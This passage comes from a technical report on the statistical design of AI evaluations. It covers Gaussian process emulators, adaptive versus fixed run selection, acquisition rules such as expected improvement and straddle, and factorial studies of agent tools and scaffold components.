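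μ<sub>n</sub>(*x*) = μ + **k**<sup>T</sup>(**K** + η**I**)<sup>−1</sup>(**y** − μ)

*v*<sub>n</sub>(*x*) = τ²[1 − **k**<sup>T</sup>(**K** + η**I**)<sup>−1</sup>**k**]

The number η, often called the nugget, is the noise variance of a score divided by τ². **I** is the identity matrix, so the nugget affects only the diagonal of the table.

These formulas are easy to work out by hand for two runs. Suppose that the only factor is temperature, from 0 to 1, and that the evaluator has tested 0.2 and 0.8 and wants to predict the score at 0.5. Let *r* be the correlation between 0.5 and either tested point, and ρ the correlation between the two tested points. Both runs get the same weight, *r*/(1 + η + ρ), and the posterior variance is

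τ²[1 − 2*r*²/(1 + η + ρ)]

With no noise and τ² = 1, a length-scale of 0.3 gives *r* = 0.61, ρ = 0.14 and a posterior variance of about 0.35, so the two runs remove nearly two thirds of the variance at the middle of the range. With a length-scale of 0.05, *r* is about 0.00000002 and the posterior variance is still about 1, so the runs provide practically no information about the middle.

Suppose that the prior mean is 50 points, the prior standard deviation is 10 points, and the two scores are 60 and 70. With an assumed length-scale of 0.3, the prediction at 0.5 is 66.0, with a standard error of 5.9. With the same scores but an assumed length-scale of 0.05, the prediction is 50 with a standard error of 10, the same as before any testing.

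### The nugget

In theory, a simulator without noise needs no nugget. Deng and colleagues explain that people usually include a tiny one anyway, because the matrix can otherwise be impossible to invert accurately. For AI systems, the nugget is much larger and represents the noise in the measured pass rate. A pass-or-fail run has a noise variance of about 2,500 squared percentage points when the pass rate is near one half, so an average over 200 separately drawn tasks has a noise variance of 12.5. Dividing by τ² = 100 gives a nugget of 0.125.

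| Tasks for each configuration | Nugget | Prediction at 0.5 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 0 | 66.0 | 5.9 |
| 200 | 0.125 | 64.4 | 6.5 |
| 20 | 1.25 | 57.6 | 8.3 |

Noisier scores have less influence, so the prediction moves toward the prior mean. Going from 200 tasks to an unlimited number reduces the standard error only from 6.5 to 5.9 points. Most of the remaining error comes from the distance to the tested points, so a run closer to 0.5 would help more than extra tasks at 0.2 and 0.8.

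### Why a design for an average can be fixed in advance

If the kernel and the noise are known, the observed scores **y** affect the posterior mean but not the posterior variance, which depends only on which configurations the evaluator tests. Scores of 60 and 70 leave the same variance at 0.5 as scores of 20 and 95.

This also holds for the average score over all configurations. Estimating an average from a Gaussian process is called Bayesian quadrature. For *M* configurations with equal weight, the estimate is the average of the *M* posterior means, and its variance is the sum of all the posterior covariances divided by *M*². In the temperature example, with a length-scale of 0.3 and no noise, the uncertainty about the average starts at 7.6 points. Runs at 0.2 and 0.8 reduce it to 1.5 points. Runs at 0 and 1, the maximin design for two points, reduce it only to 5.4. The evaluator can compare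 the two designs before running either.

So choosing runs adaptively gains nothing here. Suppose an adaptive rule tests 20 configurations. The final design may depend on the scores along the way, but the formula still gives the variance of the estimated average for that design. This variance can never be lower than that of the best 20-configuration design, which the evaluator could have found at the start. Wasilkowski and Wozniakowski (1984), in *Can Adaption Help on the Average?*, proved a general version of this result for linear problems, in which the target is a linear function of the surface.

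Main effects and interactions are combinations of averages, so estimating them is also a linear problem, and a fixed design is as good as any adaptive one. The same is true of mapping the whole surface when the evaluator judges the map by its average squared error. A fixed design also lets the evaluator do all the runs at the same time.

A different line of research drops the probability model and considers the worst surface in some class. *On the power of adaption* (Novak, 1996) surveys these results and finds that how much adaptive choice helps depends heavily on what is known about the problem beforehand. *On the power of adaption and randomization* (Krieg, Novak and Ullrich, 2025) summarises the main result, which is that if the problem is linear and the class is convex and symmetric, adaptive choice can reduce the worst-case error of a deterministic method by at most a factor of two.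 A class is convex if it contains every weighted average of any two of its surfaces, and symmetric if it also contains each surface with all its signs reversed.

The limit exists because some surfaces equal zero at every point the method tests. On these surfaces, an adaptive method receives only zeros, so it always tests the same points and could have chosen them in advance. A surface that is zero at those points and large everywhere else gives the same results as its negative, so the method has to give one answer for both.

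If the score is known to always rise with the token budget, the class of possible score functions is not symmetric, because the negative of a rising function is a falling one. For classes that are convex but not symmetric, the gain from adaptivity with *n* measurements could be larger, up to a factor of 4(*n* + 1)². Methods that choose some measurements at random can also benefit from adaptivity, even on some symmetric classes.

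### When adaptivity helps

Many evaluation goals, such as finding the best configuration, are nonlinear. An evaluator looking for the best configuration can ignore low-scoring regions, but has to see some scores to know where they are. An average gives low-scoring and high-scoring regions the same weight.

Finding a threshold is the clearest example of how sequential choice can help. Suppose the pass rate rises steadily with the token budget, and the evaluator wants the budget at which it crosses 50%. With *n* noiseless measurements chosen in advance, the best possible worst-case error is 1/(2(*n* + 1)) of the range. Bisection measures at the midpoint of the range, keeps the half that contains the crossing, and repeats, so its worst-case error is 1/2<sup>*n*+1</sup> of the range. With ten measurements, these errors are 4.5% and 0.05% of the range.

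AI evaluations cannot gain this much, because their measurements are noisy. At a budget where the true pass rate is 52%, the evaluator would need about 2,500 runs to reduce the standard error to 1 point and be reasonably sure that the rate is above 50%. Each bisection step close to the 50% crossing would take at least that many runs.

Similar results hold for finding an extreme value. Calvin, Hefter and Herzwurm (2016), in *Adaptive Approximation of the Minimum of Brownian Motion*, studied a very rugged Gaussian process whose kernel is known exactly. With any fixed design, the average error falls no faster than 1/√*n*, so halving it takes at least four times as many measurements. Their adaptive algorithm repeatedly splits the interval most likely to contain a value well below the lowest one so far. They proved that its error can be made to fall faster than any chosen power of 1/*n* by setting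 one parameter.

These measurements were also noiseless, which matters for how fast a search is guaranteed to approach the maximum. *Exponential Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Bandits with Deterministic Observations* (De Freitas, Smola and Zoghi, 2012) proves that without noise, the gap to the best value shrinks almost exponentially, under some conditions on the surface. The earlier guarantee for noisy measurements was a rate of roughly 1/√*t* after *t* measurements.

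The worst case is much less favourable even without noise. Bull (2011), in *Convergence rates of efficient global optimization algorithms*, proved that no method can guarantee an error that shrinks faster than *n*<sup>−ν/d</sup>, where *n* is the number of measurements, *d* is the number of factors and ν measures the smoothness of the surface. A fixed, evenly spread design achieves this rate. His proof divides the space into 2*n* cells and places a narrow dip in one of them. Any method leaves at least half of the cells untested, and the scores elsewhere don't indicate where the dip is.

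A serious fault that occurs in only a few isolated configurations is this kind of dip. If scores get gradually worse around the fault, adaptive search helps because it can use nearby results to locate it. If nearby scores show no such decline, no strategy is better than even coverage.

Adaptivity can also help with linear goals when the evaluator has to learn the kernel. The posterior variance then depends on the scores, because the scores affect the estimated length-scales. If temperature seems to hardly matter in the first 50 runs, the evaluator can use the next 50 to cover the other factors.

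### Rules for choosing the next run

Sequential methods usually calculate a number for every untested configuration and run the one with the highest value. Different goals lead to different rules.

The simplest rule for mapping the surface is maximum variance, which picks the configuration with the largest posterior variance. If the kernel is known, this rule only produces a fixed design one point at a time.

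For an average, the Bayesian-quadrature rule picks the run that most reduces the variance of the estimated average. If *c*(*x*) is the average posterior covariance between *x* and all the configurations, the reduction from one run at *x* is

*c*(*x*)²/(*v*<sub>n</sub>(*x*) + noise variance)

A run is valuable if its result is uncertain and correlates with many other results. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) use this rule in *ProEval* to choose test questions for AI models. They point out that whole batches can be computed in advance because the rule does not use the observed scores.

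For finding the best configuration, a popular rule is expected improvement. Jones, Schonlau and Welch (1998), in *Efficient Global Optimization of Expensive Black-Box Functions*, gave a practical way to compute it. Let *b* be the best score so far, and *s* the square root of the posterior variance. A new run improves on *b* by the amount it exceeds *b*, or by zero if it does not. Averaging this over the normal distribution of possible scores gives

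EI(*x*) = (μ<sub>n</sub>(*x*) − *b*) Φ(*z*) + *s* φ(*z*), with *z* = (μ<sub>n</sub>(*x*) − *b*)/*s*

where Φ and φ are the standard normal distribution and density functions. Expected improvement rises with both the predicted score and the uncertainty, so the search alternates between promising regions and unexplored ones. It also suggests when to stop, since the evaluator can compare the expected gain with the cost of another run.

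The formula assumes that *b* is a true score. With noise, the best observed score is partly luck. If 100 configurations all have a true pass rate of 50% and each attempts 20 tasks of its own, the highest observed rate will be about 27 points too high on average. Setting *b* to that rate would make expected improvement far too small everywhere. One remedy is to set *b* to the highest posterior mean among the tested configurations, because the emulator shrinks noisy scores toward the prior mean.

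Level-set estimation finds the region where the score is above or below a threshold θ, such as the set of configurations that fail a safety requirement. Betti, Chatzi and Tiso (2026), in *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models*, describe several rules for this, including one known as straddle, which picks the configuration with the highest value of

1.96*s* − |μ<sub>n</sub>(*x*) − θ|

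This favours configurations whose predicted scores are uncertain and close to the threshold θ. A run with a predicted score far from θ is less useful because the evaluator already knows which side it is on. *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation* gives a related algorithm that tracks an interval for each configuration's score and narrows it until it lies entirely on one side of the threshold.

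The temperature example shows how much these rules can differ. The runs at temperatures 0.2 and 0.8 scored 60 and 70, the length-scale is 0.3, there is no noise, and a score below 55 counts as a failure.

| Goal | Rule | Next temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Map the surface | Maximum variance | 0 or 1, with 0.5 almost level |
| Estimate the average | Bayesian quadrature | 0.5 |
| Find the best setting | Expected improvement | About 0.6 |
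| Find the failure region | Straddle | 0 |

A run at temperature 0.5 reduces the standard error of the average from 1.5 to about 0.4 points. A run at 0 would reduce it very little, because few other temperatures are close to 0. But 0 is the best choice for finding failures, where the predicted score is 56.5 with a standard error of 5.9. An evaluator should decide on the goal before choosing a rule, and a campaign with two goals may have to split its budget.

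Running one configuration at a time is slow. Betti and colleagues describe choosing batches with rules like straddle. After adding each configuration, the evaluator updates the posterior variance, which needs no new score, but leaves the posterior mean unchanged until all the batch's results arrive. This prevents the batch from clustering in one spot.

Evaluators also choose how many tasks to run on each configuration, and running more tasks gives a less noisy score but costs more. In *Truncated Variance Reduction*, Bogunovic, Scarlett and colleagues give a single algorithm for both the best-configuration and level-set goals, with guarantees that cover the case where less noisy measurements cost more. A test on 20 tasks may be enough for a configuration far from the threshold.

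### How error bars go wrong

The formulas above are exact if the kernel is correct, the correlation depends only on the distance between configurations, and the noise is independent and normal. Any of these assumptions can fail in AI evaluations.

Assuming too long a length-scale can make the emulator overconfident. If the evaluator in the temperature example assumes 0.3 when the true value is 0.05, the reported standard error at temperature 0.5 is 5.9 points, but the typical error is actually 12.5 points. That is worse than the 10-point error from ignoring the data and guessing the prior mean. A nominal 95% interval would contain the true score only about 65% of the time. Assuming 0.05 when the true value is 0.3 is less dangerous, because it wastes the information in the two scores but the reported standard error of 10 points is accurate.

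In practice, evaluators estimate the length-scales and the prior variance from the scores, usually by maximum likelihood, which picks the values that make the observed scores most probable. They then use these estimates in the formulas as if they were the true values. Jones and colleagues expect this to understate the error slightly in small samples. They recommend about ten initial runs per factor, or about 50 for five factors.

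Estimated parameters can cause much worse problems in a search. Bull proved that, for some smooth surfaces, expected improvement with standard estimates will probably never get close to the minimum. The estimated prior variance can shrink toward zero as runs accumulate, so the error bars in unexplored regions become too small and the search avoids those regions. His counterexamples contain flat stretches, which are practically impossible under a Gaussian process.

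One fix is to use a small share of the runs, such as one in ten, on configurations chosen at random. Bull proved that this restores convergence at close to the best possible worst-case rate. Another is to estimate the kernel from a first batch and then keep it fixed. The convergence proofs in *Convergence properties of the expected improvement algorithm* (2007) then still apply, but they assume that the estimated kernel is correct.

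Evaluators can check the emulator's error bars without extra runs. Jones and colleagues leave out one score at a time, predict it from the rest, and divide the prediction error by its reported standard error. If the emulator is adequate, nearly all the results should lie between −3 and 3. On one standard test function with 21 points, one result was about 4 and the others showed a clear trend. After they took logarithms of the outputs, all the results were within the range. The predictions were still not very accurate, but the error bars now reflected that.

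**Correlation that changes across the space.** Under a stationary kernel, the correlation between two configurations depends only on the distance between them. If the surface is flat in one region and changes abruptly in another, the estimated length-scale will be a compromise between the two. The error bars will then be too wide in the flat region and too narrow near the change.

A jump, like the one *Instrumenting Failure* found between temperatures of 0 and 0.2, is the extreme case. An emulator with a smooth kernel fits a slope instead of a step, and Betti and colleagues note that this can put the boundary of a failure region in the wrong place. If the score jumps from 80 to 20, a search for configurations that score close to a threshold of 50 will also find none.

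**Noise with unequal variance.** According to *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (2018), almost all work on Bayesian optimization assumes independent normal noise with the same variance everywhere. Pass-or-fail scores don't have the same variance everywhere. With 200 tasks, the standard error is 3.5 points at a pass rate of 50% but 1.5 points at 95%. An emulator with a single nugget (one noise variance for all scores) therefore gives too little weight to scores near 95% and too much to those near 50%. It may also predict pass rates above 100%.

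Dependent noise can be a bigger problem. Suppose that 100 configurations attempt the same 200 tasks, and that half of the noise variance comes from some tasks being harder than others for every configuration. Noise would add 0.35 points to the standard error of the overall average if it were independent, but it actually adds 2.5 points. Testing more configurations on the same tasks would barely reduce this.

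For comparisons between configurations, the independence assumption instead overstates the error. The shared part of the noise cancels when the evaluator subtracts one score from another, so the standard error of a difference is 3.5 points, while the assumption gives 5. Using the same tasks for every configuration is therefore sensible for finding the best one, provided the emulator includes the shared noise.

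### Emulators for jumps, categories and unequal noise

Treed Gaussian processes handle jumps by dividing the space into boxes and fitting a separate Gaussian process in each one. For example, one box might contain temperatures below 0.1 and another the rest. The emulator can then have a step at the border and a different length-scale on each side. But each box needs enough runs of its own. Betti and colleagues also warn that the computation gets harder as jumps become more numerous or complicated.

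When only the failure region matters, one proposed method labels each tested configuration as above or below the threshold, instead of predicting its score, and fits a boundary between the two groups. New runs are then spread out along the estimated boundary. The method assumes noiseless outputs, so an evaluator would first need to run enough tasks per configuration to make the labels reliable.

Deep Gaussian processes are better suited to gradual changes in ruggedness. They use one Gaussian process to transform the inputs and a second to predict the score from the transformed inputs. The first process can stretch regions where scores change quickly and compress regions where they hardly change, so a single length-scale works for the second process. The simple formulas for the posterior no longer apply, and the transformation is difficult to learn from 100 noisy scores.

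Categorical factors need a kernel that does not rely on numbering the categories. A common solution is to multiply the kernel for the continuous factors by a table of correlations between categories. If scaffolds A and B have a correlation of 0.9, a noiseless score for A reduces the variance for B at the same temperature and budget by 0.9², or 81%. With a correlation of 0.5 the reduction is 25%, and with a correlation of zero each scaffold has to be learned separately.

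One hundred configurations may be enough to estimate the six correlations in a full table for four scaffolds, but they are too few for the 190 in a full table for 20 prompt wordings. The simplest alternative is to assume the same correlation for every pair of wordings. Another is to use a language model to convert each wording into a list of numbers and apply an ordinary kernel to those numbers, which helps only if wordings with similar numbers also get similar scores.

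Unequal noise is the easiest problem to fix. The evaluator replaces η**I** with a diagonal matrix with a separate noise variance for each configuration. In the temperature example, if the run at 0.2 used 200 tasks and the run at 0.8 used 20, their weights in the prediction at 0.5 would be 0.51 and 0.24.

Noise variances estimated from small samples can be misleading. A configuration that passes 20 out of 20 tasks has an estimated noise variance of zero, so the emulator would treat its score as exact. A safer approach is to model the passes and failures directly. The Gaussian process then describes a hidden quantity that can take any value, and a fixed curve converts it into a pass rate between 0 and 100%.

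The posterior then no longer has an exact formula. For human perception experiments with yes-or-no answers, *Look-Ahead Acquisition Functions for Bernoulli Level Set Estimation* (Letham et al., 2022) derives formulas for how one more answer would change the estimated probability that a point lies below a threshold. The posterior variance in such a model also depends on the observed results, so the theorem about fixed designs no longer holds exactly. Even when estimating an average, an evaluator can benefit from first running a few tasks on every configuration and then giving more tasks to those with pass rates near 50%, where each result is noisiest.

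## Simulation studies that compare designs when the answer is known

Theorems about designs describe how errors shrink as runs accumulate, or how large an error can be in the worst case, but they don't show which design predicts best with 50 or 100 runs. Researchers study this by simulation. They take a function they can compute anywhere, fit an emulator using only its values at each design's points, and compare the emulator's predictions with the true values at other points.

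### Comparisons on test functions

Deng and colleagues tested five kinds of optimised Latin hypercube on four formulas with three, five, six and nine inputs, using 50 to 300 runs. The designs included maximin and maximum-projection Latin hypercubes, and "uniform projection" designs, which are meant to cover every pair of inputs evenly. They repeated each comparison 50 times. No design had the lowest error in every comparison, and they judged the designs' performance comparable.

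On a fifth function, which gives the position of a robot arm with four segments, the ranking of the designs depended on the number of runs. The maximin design had the largest prediction errors when there were few runs. With more runs, Latin hypercubes based on orthogonal arrays had the largest, although they have the strongest guarantee for estimating an average.

Mak and Joseph (2025), in *Robust designs for Gaussian process emulation of computer experiments*, found larger differences. They proposed two new designs. Support points keep each point close to a typical place in the region while pushing the points apart. Projected support points also do this for subsets of the factors. They compared six designs on Gaussian-process surfaces with five factors, over a range of length-scales. They scored each design by its lowest efficiency across the length-scales, where efficiency is the lowest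 error among the six designs divided by the design's own error. A score of 0.5 means that the design's error can be twice that of the best design.

These are the efficiencies of five of the designs with 120 runs:

| Design | Smooth, all five factors matter | Smooth, two matter | Rough, all five matter | Rough, two matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support points | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| Projected support points | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
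| Maximin Latin hypercube | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Maximum projection | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Minimax | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.55 |

Most of the differences are modest, but the minimax design's error can be more than twice the best when only two factors matter. Its average efficiencies on four standard test functions were also low, between 0.27 and 0.70, compared with 0.91 to 0.99 for the two new designs. Deng and colleagues found no such outlier, probably because they compared only Latin hypercubes, which cover the range of every factor.

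The researchers who ran the comparison also proposed the new designs, and some of the differences may be due to chance. On one of the test functions, the efficiency of the minimax design was 0.48 with 50 runs, 0.23 with 70 and 0.72 with 90. These jumps suggest a single design of each size is not enough to rank methods that perform similarly.

Chen, Loeppky and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis Methods for Computer Experiments*, warn that comparisons of emulators easily mislead without a systematic assessment. According to the summary in *Distance-distributed design for Gaussian process surrogates* (Zhang, Cole and Gramacy, 2018), they found that the details of the Gaussian process, such as the kernel, often make little difference in practice, but the choice of design has a large effect. The number of runs may matter even more than the design. Liu compared the two on several examples in a 2005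 study and concluded that it does.

### When only a few factors matter

The minimax design fails for the same reason as a grid does. With 25 points and two factors, Mak and Joseph's minimax design was almost exactly a five-by-five grid. It covered the square well, but tested only about five different values of each factor.

Suppose an evaluator has 64 runs for three continuous factors, including temperature, each scaled from 0 to 1. A grid uses the values 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 for each factor. If only temperature affects the score, the grid tests only four temperatures, with 16 runs at each. If the score is high only for temperatures between 0.45 and 0.55, the grid has no runs in that band. A random sample of 64 configurations would miss the band about 0.1% of the time, and a Latin hypercube of the same size would always put at least five points in it.

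A function has low effective dimension if it depends mainly on a few of its inputs. In 2012, James Bergstra and Yoshua Bengio used this idea to argue for random search over grid search when tuning neural networks. But if all three factors in the example matter equally, the grid's 64 combinations are no longer near-repeats, and random search loses most of its advantage.

Mak and Joseph's results suggest that a good design can improve on random search by covering both the whole space and subsets of its factors. Low-discrepancy sequences do not always do this with few runs. For example, Deng and colleagues plotted the first ten points of a four-factor Faure sequence and found that they covered some pairs of factors unevenly. An evaluator who expects only a few factors to matter should check the coverage of single factors and pairs before starting the runs.

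### Why maximin designs are poor for learning the length-scale

Estimating an emulator's length-scale requires some pairs of configurations that are close together, and a maximin design is built to avoid such pairs. Most comparisons of space-filling designs nevertheless assume that the length-scale is known or easy to estimate.

The five-point design for temperature and token budget shows the problem. Its closest points are 0.45 apart, so the correlation between their scores is about 0.00005 with a length-scale of 0.1 and even smaller with a length-scale of 0.05. The scores look unrelated in both cases, so they cannot be used to identify the right length-scale. For two configurations only 0.1 apart, the correlation would be 0.61 with the longer length-scale and 0.14 with the shorter one. Several such pairs would help to distinguish the two.

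Zhang and colleagues compared how accurately different designs estimate the length-scale of a Gaussian process. They generated surfaces with two to six inputs from processes with known length-scales, then estimated each length-scale from the scores of 8 to 128 runs. They used 1,000 designs of each kind for each of 30 true length-scales. Random designs and ordinary Latin hypercubes gave more accurate estimates than maximin designs with two to five inputs, but maximin designs were more accurate with six. They attribute this to maximin designs putting many of their points in corners, since the distances between corners become more varied as the number of inputs grows.

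A poor first batch can also spoil the later runs. Another experiment started with eight runs on a slightly noisy function of two inputs, then added 56 more using the maximum-variance rule. Over 1,000 repetitions, random starting designs led to much smaller errors than maximin designs or Latin hypercubes. When the initial points are too far apart, the estimated length-scale tends to be too long. The rule then tends to place new runs at the edges of the region, which adds few close pairs, so the estimate stays too long even though the emulator updates it after every run.

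Maximin starts were also the worst in searches for the minimum of a function with many local minima. The best starts there came from a new kind of Latin hypercube, optimised for a mix of short and medium distances between points.

The evidence for that new design is mixed. When Deng and colleagues tested it, it had the lowest errors on the robot arm function with few runs, but the highest errors on the other four functions. Those high errors may occur because, with 50 or more runs and few inputs, ordinary designs already have enough close pairs, so adding more wastes runs. Zhang and colleagues themselves consider maximin designs and Latin hypercubes excellent when the length-scale is known.

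For AI evaluations, a reasonable compromise is a Latin hypercube with a few extra configurations placed close to existing ones. This matters most when the first batch is small and will guide later choices. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that repeating runs of the same configuration may help separate noise from real variation in the surface. Their own simulations had no noise, so they did not need repeated runs.

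### The rule of ten runs per input

Jones and colleagues' recommendation of about ten initial runs per factor began as a rule of thumb. Loeppky, Sacks and Welch (2009), in *Choosing the Sample Size of a Computer Experiment*, examined when it works, using simulated surfaces and real simulators with 4 to 20 inputs. They usually aimed for a typical prediction error below 10% of the output range.

One of their examples was a simulation of a protein's response to a chemical signal in yeast, with four inputs. The error was below 5% of the range with 20 runs and 2.8% with the rule's 40 runs. They then used the fitted emulator to generate artificial surfaces, from which they estimated that 80 runs would halve the error. Runs of the real simulator confirmed this almost exactly.

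This was an easy function. Difficulty depends on how strongly the output responds to all the inputs together, and on whether a few inputs account for most of that response. A function with 20 inputs may be no harder than one with five if 15 of the 20 hardly matter. But if many inputs have strong effects, ten runs per input will give poor predictions, and accuracy will improve only slowly with further runs. Loeppky and colleagues therefore advise against going beyond ten runs per input on a difficult function unless a huge number of runs is possible. The first batch is still useful because it shows how difficult the function is.

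Harari, Bingham and colleagues (2018) likewise found that the rule tends to fail for simulators that are complicated or have many inputs. They instead calculate the sample size from how rough they expect the surface to be. A highly complex simulator with a strict accuracy target can need 100 to 10,000 runs per input.

An evaluator should be careful about applying the rule to AI systems, for two reasons. The first is that a categorical factor can have many levels. The illustration with 4,000 configurations has five factors, so the rule suggests testing 50 configurations. But one of the factors is prompt wording, which has 20 levels, so each wording would appear in only two or three of the 50.

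The other reason is noise. The rule comes from noiseless simulators, so a "run" in the rule corresponds to an AI configuration with a precisely measured score. Suppose pass rates range over 40 points and each configuration attempts 200 tasks. The standard error of a score near 50% is then 3.5 points, or almost 9% of the range. Even a perfect emulator would seem to have an error of almost 9% when checked against measured scores. The evaluator could reduce this error by running more tasks per configuration, but not by adding configurations.

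### Evidence from configurable software

Software engineers have a similar problem with programs that have many options. Some programs are fast enough that researchers can measure every configuration, which gives a more realistic test of a design than a formula does. *LLM4Perf* (Wang, Li and Ding, 2025) measured every configuration of a compression program, Java's memory manager, the database SQLite and the video encoder x264. The number of configurations ranged from 1,200 to 13,824, and each result was an average over ten runs.

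They compared nine ways of choosing 10 to 70 configurations. For each method, they trained a prediction model on the chosen configurations and tested it on all the others. The table shows the errors of one type of model, based on decision trees, when trained on 70 configurations. Lower is better, and each column has its own scale.

| How the method chooses configurations | Compression time | Java pause time | SQLite response time | Video encoding time |
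|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 1.82 | 2.82 | 0.043 | 3.97 |
| As different as possible from earlier ones | 1.77 | 2.62 | 0.042 | 4.05 |
| Where the prediction is most uncertain | 1.93 | 3.81 | 0.044 | 4.93 |
| Where the predicted performance is best | 4.96 | 3.95 | 0.153 | 18.69 |
| With a language model | 1.76 | 2.71 | 0.042 | 3.64 |

The method that searches for the best configuration predicted the others poorly, with almost five times the error of random sampling on video encoding. This is expected, since it concentrates its runs in a small part of the space. Choosing the most uncertain configurations did not beat random sampling in any of these four cases either, which fits the theory that adaptive choice helps little when the goal is to map the whole surface.

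The language model had the lowest error in 77 of the 112 comparisons in the full study. It read the documentation, removed options that were unlikely to affect performance, and then chose configurations in batches after seeing earlier results. Its advantage was largest with few runs. After ten configurations, its error on compression time was 2.3, compared with 5.8 for random sampling, but after 70 the two errors were almost equal.

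Much of the benefit came from removing options, which also improved the other methods in about 92% of cases. This is another consequence of low effective dimension, because an evaluator who can learn from the documentation which factors don't matter doesn't need runs to find out. However, these programs are well known and well documented, and a new agent scaffold may be neither.

In *Pimp My LLM*, Zine, Quinton and Rouvoy (2026) applied similar methods to software that runs language models. They listed the generation settings of the Hugging Face Transformers library, including temperature, search method and memory use, and counted about 9.4 trillion valid configurations. They tested 254 of these on 164 programming problems with three small models, repeating each test ten times.

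Two of the three sampling methods, YASA and ICPL, aim for pairwise coverage, meaning that every valid pair of settings appears in at least one configuration. The third chooses configurations at random. The table shows how well a model trained on each sample predicted held-out results. The middle column is the share of variation in energy use that the model explained.

| Sample | Configurations | Energy variation explained | Average error in energy | Average error in share of problems solved |
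|---|---|---|---|---|
| YASA | 77 | 94% | 12.2 kJ | 1 point |
| ICPL | 81 | 74% | 19.6 kJ | 2 points |
| Random | 96 | 91% | 15.9 kJ | 2 points |
| All three combined | 254 | 95% | 10.1 kJ | 1 point |

ICPL predicted energy worse than random sampling did, so pairwise coverage alone did not guarantee good predictions. Zine and colleagues attribute the combined sample's success to its diversity, but that sample was also about three times as large as the others, and the study does not separate the two explanations.

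The small errors in predicting the share of problems solved are encouraging, but they may not carry over to cases where the options have subtler effects. Some options can ruin a model's output. In one analysis, a particular setting of the penalty for repeated words reduced the share of problems solved by 65 percentage points. An effect that large is much easier to learn than a 3-point difference between two prompt wordings. The held-out results also came from the same small set of sampled configurations, so they are a limited test of predictions for the other 9.4 trillion.

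### Checking whether a test function is a fair comparison

These studies measure the relative efficiency of designs on particular surfaces. Most of the formulas are smooth and noise-free, and all of their inputs are continuous. Surfaces drawn from a Gaussian process favour the emulator even more, because they satisfy its assumptions by construction. These results don't show that an AI agent's pass rate varies in a similar way with its prompt, tools and scaffold.

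After the first batch, an evaluator can partly check whether the real surface behaves as the emulator assumes, using a method that Loeppky and colleagues applied to simulators. The evaluator fits the emulator, uses it to generate many artificial surfaces, and calculates the leave-one-out prediction error on each. For an AI system, the artificial scores should include realistic noise. If the error on the real scores is much larger than on nearly all the artificial ones, the emulator's assumptions probably don't hold, and rankings of designs from simulation studies are a poor guide for choosing the next batch.

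## Factorial experiments on AI systems: do settings add up or interact?

Factorial experiments can show whether the effects of an AI system's settings add up or interact, which simulation studies can't. In a full factorial, the evaluator tests every combination of the chosen levels and can then estimate every main effect and interaction from the scores. This takes 8 configurations for three on/off factors, 32 for five and 32,768 for 15.

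### A full factorial with three tools

In *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization*, Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues (2026) studied an agent based on GPT-5.2 that translates mathematical statements into the language of the proof checker Lean. They switched three tools on and off. The feedback tool compiles the agent's code and returns any errors, the search tool looks up definitions, and the drafting tool gets a first version from a smaller, specialised model. The agent attempted 400 theorems with each combination of tools. The table shows the percentage of translations that compiled and that two AI judges both accepted as faithful.

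| Other tools | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.75 | 61.25 |
| Drafting | 24.50 | 58.75 |
| Search | 33.00 | 62.00 |
| Drafting and search | 36.00 | 60.50 |

The main effects are 32.3 points for feedback, 6.8 for search and 0.9 for drafting. Search and drafting also clearly interact with feedback. Search adds 12.4 points without feedback but only 1.2 with it, probably because the compiler's error messages contain much of the same information. Drafting adds 3.9 points without feedback but lowers the score by 2.0 with it.

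When every factor has two levels and the design is balanced, each effect contributes the square of half its size to the variance. Feedback contributes 261 squared points, search 11.6 and drafting 0.2, and the total variance is 283. The additive share *a*, the fraction of the variance that comes from main effects, is therefore 96%.

### Half fractions and aliasing

A fractional factorial tests only a selected part of the full grid. Suppose that Zhang and colleagues had tested only the four configurations with an odd number of tools: each tool alone, and all three together. Each tool is on in two of these configurations and off in the other two. The four configurations with no tools or two tools are equally balanced. The two halves give these estimates:

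| Main effect | All eight configurations | One or three tools | No tools or two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | +32.3 | +32.1 | +32.5 |
| Search | +6.8 | +3.9 | +9.8 |
| Drafting | +0.9 | −4.6 | +6.5 |

The estimate for feedback is reliable, but drafting looks harmful in one half and useful in the other. In the half with one or three tools, drafting is on exactly when feedback and search are either both on or both off. The drafting estimate is therefore the sum of drafting's own effect and the interaction between feedback and search. These effects are aliased, meaning that they cannot be separated with this design, even by testing the same four configurations on more theorems.

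The half fraction is much better at estimating the overall average. The four configurations with one or three tools average 44.8, and all eight average 44.5. Four different configurations chosen at random would typically miss the average of all eight by 6.4 points.

The resolution of a fractional design describes which effects it aliases, meaning that they cannot be estimated separately. *Probabilistic Factorial Experimental Design for Combinatorial Interventions* (2025) explains that a resolution V design keeps main effects and pairwise interactions separate from one another. With five on/off factors, such a design can use 16 of the 32 configurations. Each main effect is aliased only with a four-factor interaction, and each pairwise interaction only with a three-factor interaction.

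Two studies of how to train small language models used this design. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) trained each of its 16 configurations twice. One run of each is just enough to estimate 16 unknowns: the average, five main effects and ten pairwise interactions. The second run made it possible to estimate the noise as well. *Staged Factorial Screening for Budget-Constrained Micro-Pretraining* (Chavarro Polania, 2026) repeated the design with five random seeds (different random starting points). One factor that had seemed to matter in a single-seed pilot no longer had a detectable effect.

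### Five components of an agent

In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) applied the full factorial to five components of agent scaffolds: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. Each component was a block of text added to the system prompt. The benchmarks were HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The study covered 118 configurations and over 32,000 evaluations on five models that were modest by 2026 standards: Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, two small Qwen models and Claude Haiku 4.5.

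For the 8B Llama model on HotpotQA, main effects alone explain 91.6% of the variance across all 32 subsets. Adding the ten pairwise interactions raises this only to 93.7% and lowers the share of variance explained when predicting left-out configurations from 87% to 75%, so the extra terms mostly fit noise.

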